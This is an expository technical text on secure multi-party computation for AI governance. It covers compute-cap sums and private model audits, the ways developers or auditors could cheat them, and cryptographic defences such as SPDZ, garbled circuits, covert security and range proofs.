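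Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that when two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds, one of them can bias the result by at least the order of 1/r. More rounds can reduce the bias but never remove it. Before the first message, neither party can do better than guess how the coin will land, and after the last message both know. Because the messages arrive one after another, at some point one party can predict the result better than the other, and it can stop if it dislikes the likely result. The other party then has to settle for whatever result it can work out alone.

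The result also rules out fairness for some ordinary functions. Two parties could toss a coin by each choosing a random bit and computing the exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. If they could compute that function fairly, they would have a fair coin toss, which the result rules out. Some other functions can be computed fairly, so that neither party can keep the output from the other, but no method works for every function.

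Halpern and Teague reach a related conclusion by looking at incentives. They assume that each party wants to learn the result and also prefers that few others do. In the last round, a party gains nothing by sending its message, because it will receive the others' messages anyway. The second-last round then effectively becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They prove that under these assumptions no protocol with a commonly known limit on its running time can work for any function whose output varies, and note that all standard MPC protocols have such a limit. Randomised protocols, in which the parties can't tell in advance when the exchange will end, avoid the problem.

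*A Rational Approach to Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) states a desirable property for a private audit: if one of the two parties is honest, the other can't get the result alone. Without this property, a developer that sees a failing score first can cut the connection and blame a technical fault. The two sides could agree to count an interrupted audit as a failure, but then a hostile auditor could fail any model by disconnecting. In either case, each side can blame the other, and no third party observed what happened.

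Stopping early is more dangerous if the parties are allowed to try again. Suppose a protocol prevents B from announcing a false total, but B is the first to learn that the total is 75. B claims a network fault and enters 14 instead of 30 in the second run, which lowers the total to 59. In the ideal world, B has to choose its input before it sees any result, but an unrestricted restart lets B change its input afterwards. An agreement that allows restarts should therefore make the developers commit to their inputs before the first run and use the same ones in the second.

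The eight developers are better off than two parties, since protocols for an honest majority can guarantee everyone a result. Su and colleagues' protocol guarantees one if fewer than a third of the servers that add the inputs are malicious, and it also guarantees that malicious servers can't leave out an honest participant's input. Prio, an earlier system they compare it with, keeps inputs private as long as one server is honest but loses the result if a single server crashes. Such strong privacy is hard to combine with a guaranteed result because if it takes all of the servers to reconstruct the total, no smaller group can read the inputs, but any one server can block the result.

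### When lying costs the liar the answer

A developer that can lie won't necessarily want to. In *Non-cooperative computation*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) ask which functions self-interested parties would compute truthfully if a perfectly trustworthy centre did the calculation. They assume that each party wants above all to know the function's correct value (correctness). It cares about keeping the others from knowing that value (exclusivity) only if correctness is assured. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish a paper, but would rather be its sole author.

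Party i has a true input v_i and makes two choices. It declares some value f_i(v_i) to the centre, and when the centre announces an answer r, it concludes that the true answer is g_i(r, v_i). An honest party declares v_i and believes r. The function w is non-cooperatively computable if nobody gains by departing from this while all the others are honest. Formally, for every party i, every strategy (f_i, g_i) and every true input v_i, at least one of these has to hold, where v_−i stands for the inputs of all the other parties:

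- g_i(w(f_i(v_i), v_−i), v_i) ≠ w(v_i, v_−i) for some v_−i, so the party sometimes gets the answer wrong itself.
- w(f_i(v_i), v_−i) = w(v_i, v_−i) for every v_−i, so its declaration never misleads anyone.

A sum fails this test. Suppose B used 30 but declares 10, and the centre announces a total of 55. B adds back the missing 20 and knows that the true total is 75, while the others believe 55. B can recover the true total this way whatever the others used. Nix describes the same trick with two companies that build a joint statistical model. One company enters fake data and later privately replaces it with its real data.

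The trick works only if one developer lies. If D also understates its use, by 5 units, the centre announces 50. B corrects this to 70 and D corrects it to 55, so all four developers are wrong. Truth-telling is unstable because each developer would rather be the only liar, but if several lie, none of them learns the total.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a function whose inputs and output are single bits is non-cooperatively computable if and only if it is neither reversible nor dominated. A function is reversible if flipping some party's bit always flips the output. It is dominated if one value of some party's bit determines the output regardless of the other inputs, while the other value can lead to a different output.

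The proof covers the three things a party can do after declaring the wrong bit: believe the announced answer, believe the opposite, or ignore the announcement and always conclude the same thing. Believing the announcement is always right only if the party's bit never affects the output, in which case the lie misleads nobody. Believing the opposite is always right only if the function is reversible. Ignoring the announcement is always right only if the party's true bit already determines the output. In every other case, a party that lies can no longer be certain of the correct answer.

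Exclusive or is reversible. AND, which gives 1 only if every bit is 1, is dominated because a party with a 0 already knows the answer. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) calls such a party a dictator and notes that it can learn nothing from the others. A majority vote among three or more parties is neither reversible nor dominated, so the parties would enter their true bits. For inputs other than single bits, Shoham and Tennenholtz report that parties would misstate their inputs when computing a maximum or minimum, but not a median.

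Small payments from the centre can make parties declare truthfully when a function is dominated, since the centre can reward a party for declaring the bit that settles the answer. If the inputs are independent, payments can't do this for a reversible function, because a liar can declare whichever bit pays better and correct the answer afterwards. If each party's input carries information about the others', the centre can pay more for declarations that fit the others', and Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this is enough for any function of bits. Developers' compute figures are probably related, since they all depend on the same chip supply, but the centre would have to know how closely to set these payments.

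Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, apply this approach to competitors who analyse their data jointly. Nobody can verify whether the private inputs are truthful, so Kantarcioglu and Jiang look for tasks in which telling the truth is each party's best choice.

### Does a yes-or-no answer help?

Suppose the developers learn only whether the total exceeds the cap of 60 units. Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition isn't limited to bits, so it covers this case. B used 30 units but enters 10, and learns that the reported total is within the cap. B can then infer that the others used at most 50 units between them. If they used 30 or less, the group is within the cap, and if they used between 31 and 50, it isn't. B can't tell which. With the exact total, B could have corrected for its own lie, but here the lie leaves B, like the others, without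 a reliable answer.

A developer with the assumed preferences would therefore tell the truth, provided that no developer can use more than 60 units by itself and that the protocol rejects inputs outside this range. A developer that used 70 would already know that the answer is "over", so it would lose nothing by lying. Groups can be in this position too. A, B and D used 67 units together, so if they pool their figures, they know that the cap is broken without C's figure. *Data Curation from Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022) credits Ashlagi, Klinger and Tennenholtz with extending the theory to such group deviations.

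These preferences would suit a developer that wants the total for its own planning, perhaps to see how far its rivals have got, but they probably aren't the ones that matter under a cap. A developer that wants a "pass" cares more about what the others believe than about what it learns. Entering a lower figure can change the result from "over" to "under" but never the reverse, so this developer has an incentive to enter the lowest figure the protocol accepts. If all four developers reason this way, they all enter zero.

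A yes-or-no answer makes lies harder for these developers to detect. If they saw a total of zero, they would all know that somebody had lied, because zero would be absurd. But the answer "under" is the same whether the total is 0 or 59. Hiding the total protects the developers' secrets better, but it also removes the only evidence that might have made them suspicious. B does lose the chance to learn the true total, but may care more about passing the check.

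Later work on non-cooperative computation adds other motives, but not this one. McGrew, Porter and Shoham (2003) consider parties that also want to hide their own inputs and learn the inputs of others. They analyse all 24 rankings of the four motives, which reduce to four distinct cases. In every case, a party cares only about who knows what. Nix's longer list includes efficiency and malice. It also allows that a wrong result can be more useful than a correct one, but only in the sense that a slightly wrong statistical model may predict new data better.

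Nix's remedy is to pay the parties according to how useful the joint result turns out to be, which gives them a reason to report truthfully even if no one checks their inputs. This suits a predictive model, because its errors show up when people use it. But if the developers used 75 units of compute and reported 55, nothing goes visibly wrong the next day to expose the false total.

A developer could also overstate its use. If going over the cap means that everyone has to pause, a small developer might do this to make its larger rivals stop. The protocol can't detect this either.

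### False inputs in a private audit

In an audit, the developer can give a false input by submitting a model other than the one it sells, perhaps one with extra training to refuse dangerous requests. The protocol then correctly computes the score of a model that no customer uses. Because the developer wants to pass the audit, Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem does not assure the auditor that the input is honest.

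A commitment to the model's weights would stop the developer from swapping models during the test and give inspectors something to compare with the product later. By itself, though, the commitment only fixes which model the developer entered in the test.

DataRing deals with a similar problem, since its participants may answer queries from altered data. Its servers mix in hidden test queries whose answers they can check against records they already know. An auditor might likewise mix in questions it had already put to the public product. It would need to see the model's answers to those questions as well as the overall score, and to allow for some variation, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. A developer could still pass this check by entering the real product with one dangerous ability removed, if none of the hidden questions tested that ability.

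An auditor can violate the developer's privacy by saying that its questions measure one thing and entering questions designed to find out another. Suppose the agreed output is the number of correct answers to 127 yes-or-no questions. The auditor could choose seven questions about things the developer wants to keep secret, such as whether the model recognises a passage from a private document. It enters one of them once and the others 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times, which makes 127 in all. Each possible total then matches only one combination of correct answers, so the total reveals the model's answer to all seven questions.

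If the model answers consistently, the score reveals all seven answers. A score of 83 can only be 64 + 16 + 2 + 1, so the model gave the expected answer to the questions that appeared 64, 16, 2 and 1 times, and not to the other three. The 128 possible scores can carry at most 7 bits, and the auditor has used each bit to learn a secret of its choice. The protocol has leaked nothing beyond the agreed score, which a trusted party would also have announced.

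The protocol could reject test sets that contain repeated questions, just as Su and colleagues reject inputs outside an agreed domain, but the auditor could evade this check by rewording the questions. Releasing only "pass" or "fail" cuts the leak to one bit per audit, but over seven audits the auditor could still collect the same seven answers. A stricter check would require somebody to read the questions, and letting the developer read them would give up the secrecy of the test.

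## Protocols that detect or deter deviation

No protocol can catch B when it enters 10 units instead of the 30 it used, but a stronger protocol can catch C when it alters the running total, and A when it learns that the total is 75 but announces 55. Some of these stronger protocols make such deviations almost impossible to carry out unnoticed, while others only make detection likely enough to deter cheating. All of them need more computation or communication than a semi-honest protocol. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), who compared the performance of many MPC protocols, say that high overhead, especially for security against malicious parties, is one reason adoption remains limited.

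### Proving every message correct

In 1987, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to turn any semi-honest protocol into one that withstands malicious parties. Each party first commits to its input. It then follows the original protocol and attaches to each message a zero-knowledge proof that the message is the one the protocol requires, given the committed input and the earlier messages. If a proof fails, the other parties stop.

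In the ring, C has committed to its 8 and received 459, and it has to prove that the number it sends is their sum, so it can only send 467. A has to prove that the total it announces equals the last message minus its mask, so it can't announce 55, or tell B one total and C another. The developers can also require a proof that each committed figure lies between 0 and 99, which rules out C's impossible input of −12. Everyone has to check the proofs, but only the next developer in the ring may read each message, so the developers broadcast every message encrypted, and the proofs refer to the encrypted copies.

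The parties' random choices also need protection, because a semi-honest protocol may be insecure if a party picks its "random" numbers to suit itself. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes the usual solution. Party A commits to a random number, say 300, and the others then reply openly with another, say 117. A must use the sum, 417, as its mask. The others don't know the mask because they haven't seen the 300, and A couldn't choose the mask because it committed to the 300 before seeing the 117.

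After this, a malicious developer can only commit to a false figure at the start or stop partway through. Collusion is as effective as before, because A and C can subtract their messages to find B's 30 while proving that they sent the correct ones. To prevent this, the developers would have to apply the method to a protocol that already resists collusion, such as Urabe and colleagues' random-share one.

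The method is rarely practical for complicated functions because the parties have to express the rule that produces each message as a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) and prove statements about it. For a sum, the rule is a single addition, so the proofs are much shorter.

### Authentication codes on shared numbers

An approach that needs less computation attaches a secret check to every number the parties share. The best-known version is SPDZ (pronounced "speeds"), named after Smart, Pastro, Damgård and Zakarias, who published it in 2012.

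All arithmetic is modulo a prime number p. A value x is split into random shares x_i, one for each party, that add up to x. The parties also hold shares Δ_i of a secret key Δ, which none of them knows, and shares t_i of a tag equal to Δ × x. They reveal x in three steps:

1. Each party announces its x_i. If a cheat has altered its share by d, the announced shares add up to x + d.
2. Each party calculates Δ_i × (x + d) − t_i and commits to the result.
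3. The parties open their commitments and add up the results. They accept the value only if the sum is zero.

The sum in the last step is Δ(x + d) − Δx = Δd. If nobody altered anything, d is zero and so is the sum. Otherwise, the cheat has to cancel Δd by adding some s to its own result, and the check succeeds only if Δ = −s/d. Exactly one of the p possible keys satisfies this equation, so a cheat that doesn't know Δ has a one in p chance of passing the check.

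Suppose the four developers use p = 1009 and the key is 321. C alters its share by −20 so that the total appears to be 55. The results then add up to 321 × (−20), which is 643 modulo 1009. To hide the change, C would have to subtract 643 from its own result, but it doesn't know the key, and if the key had been 322, the right number would have been 623. Any number C tries is right for only one of the 1009 possible keys. With a prime above 2^64, its chance of guessing correctly is less than one in 18 quintillion.

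The commitments in the second step stop the last party from waiting for the others' results and then choosing the number that makes the sum zero. The modulus has to be prime because otherwise some alterations are easy to hide. With the ring's modulus of 1000, a party that shifted the total by 500 would escape detection half the time, since 500 times any even key is 0 modulo 1000.

The check works as long as one party keeps its share of the key secret, so even seven colluding developers out of eight can't falsify the result. But it doesn't show who cheated, because the parties see only that the results don't add up to zero. An earlier scheme, BDOZ, gives each party its own key and requires a separate tag under every other party's key. If a tag fails, the party that checked it knows who sent it, but the sender can claim the checker is lying about its key. These tags also need more storage as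 the number of parties grows.

B can still enter a false figure without forging anything. To enter an input, B receives a random number that the parties already hold in tagged shares, say 641, and announces its input minus this number, modulo 1009. For 30 units, B would announce 30 − 641 = 398. If it announces 378 instead, the others adjust their shares and end up with a valid tag on 10.

Authentication codes have to protect the inputs before the computation begins. If developers send shares of their figures to two servers, either server could alter a figure by changing its share on arrival. *Oursourcing Private Machine Learning via Lightweight Secure Arithmetic Computation* (Garg, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence in which each participant supplies an authentication code with its input. Along with the answer, the servers compute a flag that indicates whether the inputs still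 match their codes.

The parties can add tagged numbers without sending any messages. Comparing the total with a cap also requires multiplication, which uses up random numbers a and b and their product a × b, all held in shared form. The parties can prepare these numbers before they know their inputs.

### Opening some of the garbled circuits

Two parties can also use a garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. In a private audit, the developer could write the whole calculation, from running the model to scoring its answers, as a circuit. It would then replace every 0 and 1 in the circuit with a random label and encrypt the table of each logical operation. The auditor would get the labels for the bits of its own questions by oblivious transfer, a procedure that hides from the developer which labels the auditor received. The auditor would then evaluate the circuit without seeing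 what the labels stand for.

A malicious developer could garble a different circuit, such as one that passes every model or reveals the test questions in its output. In cut-and-choose, the developer therefore sends many garbled copies of the agreed circuit, and the auditor picks some at random for the developer to open. If the opened copies are correct, the auditor evaluates the rest and accepts the majority result. To keep the chance of successful cheating below one in 2^40, about one in a trillion, the developer must send roughly 125 copies, of which the auditor opens about 75.

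If the remaining copies disagree, the auditor knows that the developer has cheated but has to continue as if the copies had agreed. This is because the developer might have built one copy to fail only if the first bit of the auditor's input is 1, and by complaining, the auditor would reveal that the bit is 1.

The developer can cheat in a similar way during the oblivious transfer by providing a valid label for 0 and an invalid one for 1. To prevent this, the auditor splits each bit into several random ones, so that whether a label fails no longer depends on the real bit. The protocol must also ensure that the developer enters the same model in every copy. For example, each copy can output a short digest of the model, computed with a formula that the auditor chooses only after the developer has committed to its input.

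A later version, developed independently by Lindell and Brandão, needs about 40 copies for the same level of security. If two copies give different results, the auditor obtains contradictory labels that an honest developer could never have produced. The auditor enters these into a second, smaller secure computation, which reveals the developer's input to the auditor. The developer doesn't find out whether this happened. In an audit, the developer's input would be the model's weights, so developers may be reluctant to accept a protocol in which a bug in their software could reveal the weights to the auditor.

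Repeated audits with the same circuit need fewer garbled circuits per run. According to Evans and colleagues, two parties that plan 1,024 runs need 5,593 garbled circuits. The auditor opens 473 and randomly assigns five of the rest to each run. A more recent method, authenticated garbling, needs only one circuit per run because it adds authentication codes to the garbled tables. It also hides the order of the table entries from both sides, so the developer can't aim an error at a particular input.

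### How many malicious parties a protocol can withstand

Larger groups can often avoid these techniques, because the honest parties can compare what they received. The first section split the number 6 into the shares 10, 3 and 7, which lie on the line 6 + 4x modulo 11. Suppose the dealer, the party that hands out the shares, gives the third party a 9 instead of a 7. Parties 1 and 2 would then reconstruct the secret as 6, parties 1 and 3 as 5, and parties 2 and 3 as 2. A dishonest developer could use such shares to put off choosing its figure.

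Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In one version for four parties, the dealer gives each party a line instead of a single number. Party 1 might get 10 + 6y and party 2 might get 3 + 8y, whose values at y = 0 are the old shares, 10 and 3. The dealer chooses the lines so that party 1's line at y = 2 equals party 2's line at y = 1. Here both are 0 modulo 11. Every pair of parties makes this comparison. If two values differ, the parties complain publicly and the dealer has to publish the disputed values. The honest parties either end up with consistent shares or reject the dealer.

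When the parties combine their shares, one of them may still lie about its own. With three parties and the shares 10, 3 and 9, any of the three could be the liar, since every pair of points fits some line. Adding a fourth party with a share of 0 identifies party 3 as the liar, because the shares of parties 1, 2 and 4 lie on the line 6 + 4x modulo 11 and party 3's doesn't. This is why secret sharing can guarantee a correct result without any other tools if fewer than a third of the parties are malicious.

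If the parties also attach authentication codes to the shares, they can recognise a false share without comparing it with so many others. Together with a broadcast channel, this raises the limit on malicious parties to just under half. The limit can't go higher because if no half of the parties can learn the secrets by pooling their shares, no half can complete the computation alone, so a malicious half can always block the result by stopping.

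| Malicious parties | Out of eight developers | What a suitable protocol guarantees | What fails above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | 2 | Inputs stay private and everyone gets a correct result | Honest parties can't always agree on which messages or shares are false |
| Fewer than half | 3 | The same, with a broadcast channel and a tiny chance of error | Colluders can read the inputs, change the result or withhold it |
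| All but one | 7 | Inputs stay private and any result is correct, but anyone can stop the protocol | No honest participant is left to protect |

The developers therefore have to choose between two risks. A protocol for an honest majority guarantees a result if three of the eight developers are malicious, but four malicious developers can read everyone's figures. SPDZ protects the figures against seven colluding developers but lets a single developer block the check.

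A two-party audit doesn't offer this choice, but adding a third party would. Evans and colleagues describe a protocol by Mohassel and colleagues in which two parties each garble the same circuit with the same random numbers, and the third checks that the two versions are identical. If only one of the three parties is malicious, at least one garbler is honest, so the third party can detect a faulty circuit without cut-and-choose. A regulator or second auditor could take this role. Later versions also guarantee that everyone gets the result. These guarantees depend on the added party not colluding with either side, which may be hard to ensure if the developer chooses and pays it.

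### Covert parties and when cheating pays

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) argue that many companies and governments would cheat, but only if they expected to get away with it. Against such parties, a protocol needs to catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive, which can be much more efficient than preventing it.

Aumann and Lindell call the probability of detection the deterrence factor, written here as e. If a party's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability q, the others must catch that party with probability at least e × q. The bound has to depend on q because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred can't be caught in half of all runs.

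For garbled circuits, they propose that the auditor open all copies but one. A developer that sends one faulty copy among ten escapes if the auditor happens to leave that copy closed, which has a probability of one in ten. With ℓ copies, and each bit of the auditor's input split into m random ones, the deterrence factor is

e = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies with each bit split in three give e = 0.5. Ten of each give about 0.9.

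Suppose a party gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if it is caught, which happens with probability e. Compared with behaving honestly, the expected benefit of cheating is (1−e)G − eL, so the agreement deters cheating if L is greater than G(1−e)/e. If a false pass is worth $90 million to a developer, the penalty must exceed $90 million when e = 0.5, $10 million when e = 0.9, and about $0.9 million when e = 0.99.

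This calculation assumes that a party gains nothing if it is caught, which is true only under the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions. Under the middle definition, a party that cheats learns the others' inputs even if it is caught. If those inputs are what it wanted, it gets the gain either way, so cheating is worthwhile whenever G exceeds eL. For e = 0.9, the penalty then has to exceed ten ninths of the gain, or $100 million in the example. An auditor whose secret questions are worth stealing should therefore insist on a protocol that meets the strongest definition. The weakest definition also lets a party's decision to cheat depend on the others' inputs, so the party might take the risk only when those inputs are especially valuable.

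A party that badly needs the correct result has something to lose by cheating, even if nobody punishes it. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* assigns a value of 1 to an honest run with a correct result, 0 to getting caught, and u⁺ to successful cheating. If cheating is caught with probability e = 0.9, it is worthwhile only if u⁺ is greater than 10. A developer that only wants to pass may not value the correct result at all, so deterring it requires an outside penalty, such as a fine.

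G and L are hard to estimate, particularly for states. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from breaking a treaty may not fear any penalty the other side can credibly threaten. The formula also assumes that parties care only about the average outcome, but a developer close to bankruptcy may gamble on a one-in-ten chance of success.

The detection probability e applies only to cheating that would be impossible in the ideal world. A developer can submit a false input even in the ideal world, so the protocol detects false inputs with probability zero, and by the same formula any gain makes submitting one worthwhile. A penalty can deter false inputs only if something outside the protocol, such as a random inspection of records, might catch the developer.

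### Evidence that convinces outsiders

A penalty also requires the parties to agree on who deserves it. Suppose the auditor reports that the developer sent a faulty circuit, and the developer replies that the auditor invented the fault to fail its model. A regulator has no way to tell which of them is lying. The developer's expected loss is then much smaller than the formula gives, and an honest developer has to worry about false accusations.

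Aumann and Lindell address part of this problem by requiring that an honest party practically never be accused of cheating. Otherwise, a cheater could blame a quirk of the protocol. They also require all honest parties to identify the same cheater. But in a two-party protocol, the auditor may be the only honest party, and plain covert security gives it no evidence of cheating that it can show anyone else.

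Asharov and Orlandi introduced publicly verifiable covert security in 2012. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing (2023)*, it lets an honest party that detects cheating produce a certificate that proves the cheating to anyone without revealing an honest party's private data. With garbled circuits, the developer signs each copy of the circuit it sends, along with the data needed to check it. If the auditor finds a faulty copy, it can publish the signed material so that anyone can repeat the check. The check doesn't use the auditor's questions, so they stay secret.

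The developer has to sign before it knows which copies the auditor will open. Otherwise it could claim a network fault whenever the auditor picked the faulty copy. The auditor therefore obtains the data for opening the copies through oblivious transfer, which hides its choice from the developer.

*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security (2021)* extends this kind of evidence to inputs that a party has committed to. During the computation, a random spot check tests whether the party's input matches its commitment. The party must sign the result before seeing it, so if the input and commitment don't match, the signature is evidence of the mismatch. In an audit, this could catch a developer that commits to one model and enters another, but it wouldn't catch one that commits to and enters a model it doesn't sell.

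Unless somebody can guarantee that the party made its commitment honestly, the chance of catching such a switch is at most one half, so by the formula above the penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain. The developer can also enter a different model, read its score and quit before signing, with no risk of being caught. An audit could prevent this by giving the score only to the auditor, who passes it on once the developer has signed.

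Aborts are a problem in larger groups too. One of the eight developers could block every compute check by submitting a faulty share, and the others might not learn who did it. In a protocol with identifiable abort, all honest parties learn who caused the abort, so they can treat the sabotage as a breach of the agreement.

Signatures can prove what a party sent, but not that it failed to send a message. The parties could post their encrypted messages to a public log with deadlines, so that everyone can see whose message is missing. A party that misses a deadline may still claim that its computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell argue that a party can save its input, random numbers and all messages to disk, then continue after a restart. They consider it highly suspicious if a crash at the critical moment also destroys the disk. They also offer a version that never treats stopping as cheating, but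 it requires a stronger form of oblivious transfer.

Publicly auditable MPC also lets people who took no part in the computation check the result. The parties publish commitments to their inputs, and the result comes with a proof that anyone can check against those commitments. Garg and colleagues designed such a protocol for machine learning, in which participants publish hashes of their inputs and the servers prove that they computed the answer from those inputs. The answer remains trustworthy even if all the servers collude, although they can then read every input and can refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues tested only a basic version without this proof.

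Public auditability would suit a compute cap, where the public has an interest in the verdict but no role in the protocol. Outsiders could detect it if all eight developers agreed to announce "under" when their committed figures added up to more than the cap, but not if all eight had committed to false figures.

### Hard problems, private channels and the December 2026 announcement

Some of these guarantees hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A share reveals nothing because every possible secret fits it equally well, and more computing power doesn't help a cheat guess a random SPDZ key. Protocols for an honest majority can rely entirely on secret sharing, authentication codes and private channels. If half or more of the parties may be malicious, these tools are not enough for some functions, so general protocols also need mathematical problems that nobody can solve in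 a reasonable time. Garbled circuits, oblivious transfer and digital signatures all depend on such problems. SPDZ does too, because the parties use encryption or oblivious transfer to prepare their tagged numbers.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. Their researchers found them independently while testing unreleased AI models. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

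A discovery of this kind can't break all of MPC, because the proofs about secret sharing and authentication codes don't depend on any computational problem being hard. Whether a protocol for two parties or a dishonest majority is at risk depends on which algorithms it uses, and outsiders can't tell until somebody names the weak ones. Meanwhile, developers can list the algorithms their protocols depend on and make sure they can replace each one.

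Even a protocol that uses only secret sharing usually sends its shares over the internet, where ordinary encryption keeps them private. An attacker who broke that encryption could collect all the shares and add them up, as if every party had colluded. The attacker could also record the traffic now and decrypt it years later, which matters more for a model's weights than for an old compute figure. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends key exchange that combines a post-quantum method with a conventional one. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, this combination is specified only for version 1.3 of TLS, the standard protocol for secure internet connections. Eight developers computing a sum could avoid the problem by exchanging long lists of random masks in person, since each message is a single number.

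Changing to post-quantum methods leaves some questions about MPC open. On November 30, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Experts cited in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* said the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The original version of SPDZ also prepares its tagged numbers with lattice-based encryption, but its parameters differ from those of the standards, so its users would need a separate assessment.

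If an attacker could forge a developer's signature, it could produce a false certificate of cheating, and a developer that had cheated could claim that the certificate against it was forged. Evidence from publicly verifiable protocols would then lose much of its value, even for old runs, unless a trusted record showed that the signature existed before anyone could forge it. Breaking the signature scheme later couldn't change a result that the parties had already computed and accepted.

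Attestation may be the hardest to repair. Anyone who could forge the signature on a chip's report about its software could claim that an enclave was running the agreed audit program when it was running something else. Parties can usually update MPC software, but the keys and algorithms that a chip uses to prove its identity may be fixed in the hardware. The NSA's December 2 statement, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), warns that these algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime and that buyers who ignore this may have to replace the hardware.

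## Experiments on checked sums and private model audits

Several research groups have built prototypes to measure how much extra work is needed to protect a protocol against malicious parties. For sums, the extra work is so small that eight developers would hardly notice it. Audits are much harder because running a large model under MPC is very slow even if all parties are semi-honest.

### Proving that a figure is in range

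Participants can keep absurd inputs out of a sum by attaching a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that an input lies between agreed limits.

The simplest method uses binary digits. B writes its 30 units as seven bits, 0011110, and splits each bit into shares. It then proves that every bit b satisfies b × b = b, which is true only of 0 and 1. Seven bits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 127, so B can't enter −12 or 50,000. Whoever adds up the shares first multiplies each one by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1, according to its bit's position, so that only the total is revealed.

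Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use another method, which relies on an eighteenth-century theorem that every whole number from 0 upwards is a sum of four squares. To prove that its figure is between 0 and 99, B would need two such sums:

- 30 = 5² + 2² + 1² + 0²
- 99 − 30 = 69 = 8² + 2² + 1² + 0²

B commits to the 30 and to the eight numbers it squares, then proves, without revealing any of these numbers, that both equations hold. The first equation shows that the figure isn't negative, and the second that it isn't above 99. B couldn't do this for −12 or 150, because squares never add up to a negative number.

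But modular arithmetic can make a negative number equal a sum of four squares. Modulo 1009, for example, −12 is the same as 997, which equals 31² + 6² + 0² + 0². B must therefore also prove that the numbers it squares are small, here no larger than 9. Ma and colleagues use an efficient but approximate proof for this, which may accept numbers many times over the limit. They do all arithmetic modulo a 253-bit prime, which is large enough that even these numbers don't wrap around.

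These checks can't detect a false input that is within the allowed range. If B enters 10 instead of 30, it can still produce a valid proof, using 10 = 3² + 1² + 0² + 0² and 89 = 9² + 2² + 2² + 0². Ma and colleagues allow for this in their guarantee, which is that malicious participants can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within the allowed range. A narrower range would leave B less room to lie, but to choose one, the other developers would need to know roughly how much compute B uses.

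### Checked sums with several servers

In 2017, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced Prio, one of the first systems to compute private sums while checking that the inputs are valid. Each participant splits its input and a proof of the input's validity among a few servers, which together check the proof without seeing the input. The participant sends each server a single message and can then go offline.

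Su and colleagues kept this arrangement in their system, SCIF, but designed it to withstand malicious servers as well. They ran both systems with four servers and 500 participants, each entering 10,000 bits. A Prio participant needed 3.6 seconds and sent 1.9 MB, while a SCIF participant needed 1.2 seconds and sent 1.3 MB. The servers took 14 seconds with Prio and 39 with SCIF. When a tenth of the participants sent invalid proofs, SCIF's server time rose to 56 seconds, and the data each server sent rose from 0.2 MB to 18 MB.

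SCIF's servers took nearly three times as long as Prio's, although some of the difference may come from how the systems were programmed rather than from SCIF's stronger protection. Either system would be fast enough for a compute cap, because eight developers entering seven bits each would submit only 56 bits in total, compared with 5 million in the experiment.

The SCIF servers had 16 processor cores each and ran in data centres in South Carolina and Oregon, so the times include real long-distance traffic. The times exclude the periods servers spent waiting for deadlines and a one-time preparation step that the prototype skipped. The prototype also lacks the broadcast channel that the protocol's security proof assumes. Each server instead sends its messages to the others one by one, so the prototype offers less protection than the protocol as designed.

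The two systems also split inputs differently, which determines what a dishonest server can do. With SCIF and four servers, B could split its 30 into 212, 640, 95 and 92, which add up to 30 modulo 1009. The first server gets every number except the first, the second gets every number except the second, and so on. Each server lacks one number, so it learns nothing about B's input. Three servers hold each number, so if one lies about it, the other two can outvote that server. But any two servers together hold all four numbers and can add them to recover the input.

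In Prio, each server holds only one piece, and no other server can replace it.

| | One server is malicious | All servers are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Prio with four servers | Inputs stay private, but the total may be wrong or missing | The servers can read every input and publish any total |
| SCIF with four servers | Inputs stay private and the total is correct | The same, and two servers are enough to read the inputs |
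| Armadillo with its single server | The server can publish any total, and privacy is unproven | The same, since there is only one |

The eight developers could also act as SCIF's servers themselves. Each number would be split into 28 pieces, and each developer would hold 21 of them. The protocol would then withstand two malicious developers, but three colluding developers could read everyone's figures. The random-share protocol of Urabe and colleagues protects each developer's figure against six colluders but does not stop them from altering the total.

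### Checked sums with a single server

A single company often runs all the servers, so it makes little sense to assume that they won't collude. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for this situation, with machine learning on phones and laptops in mind. Each participant encrypts its numbers with its own key and sends them to the server. The server adds up the encrypted numbers to get an encrypted total, which only the sum of the keys can decrypt. A committee of participants holds shares of the individual keys and adds these shares up, which lets the server reconstruct only the sum of the keys.

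A malicious participant could send a committee member a false share, and a malicious committee member could complain about a correct one. The server can tell which of them is lying because the participant commits to each share and sends it, encrypted, through the server. A committee member that complains has to reveal the share it received. The server encrypts the revealed share with the member's public key and compares the result with the encrypted share that the participant sent. If they match, the member has revealed the share it received, and the server can check that share against the commitment.

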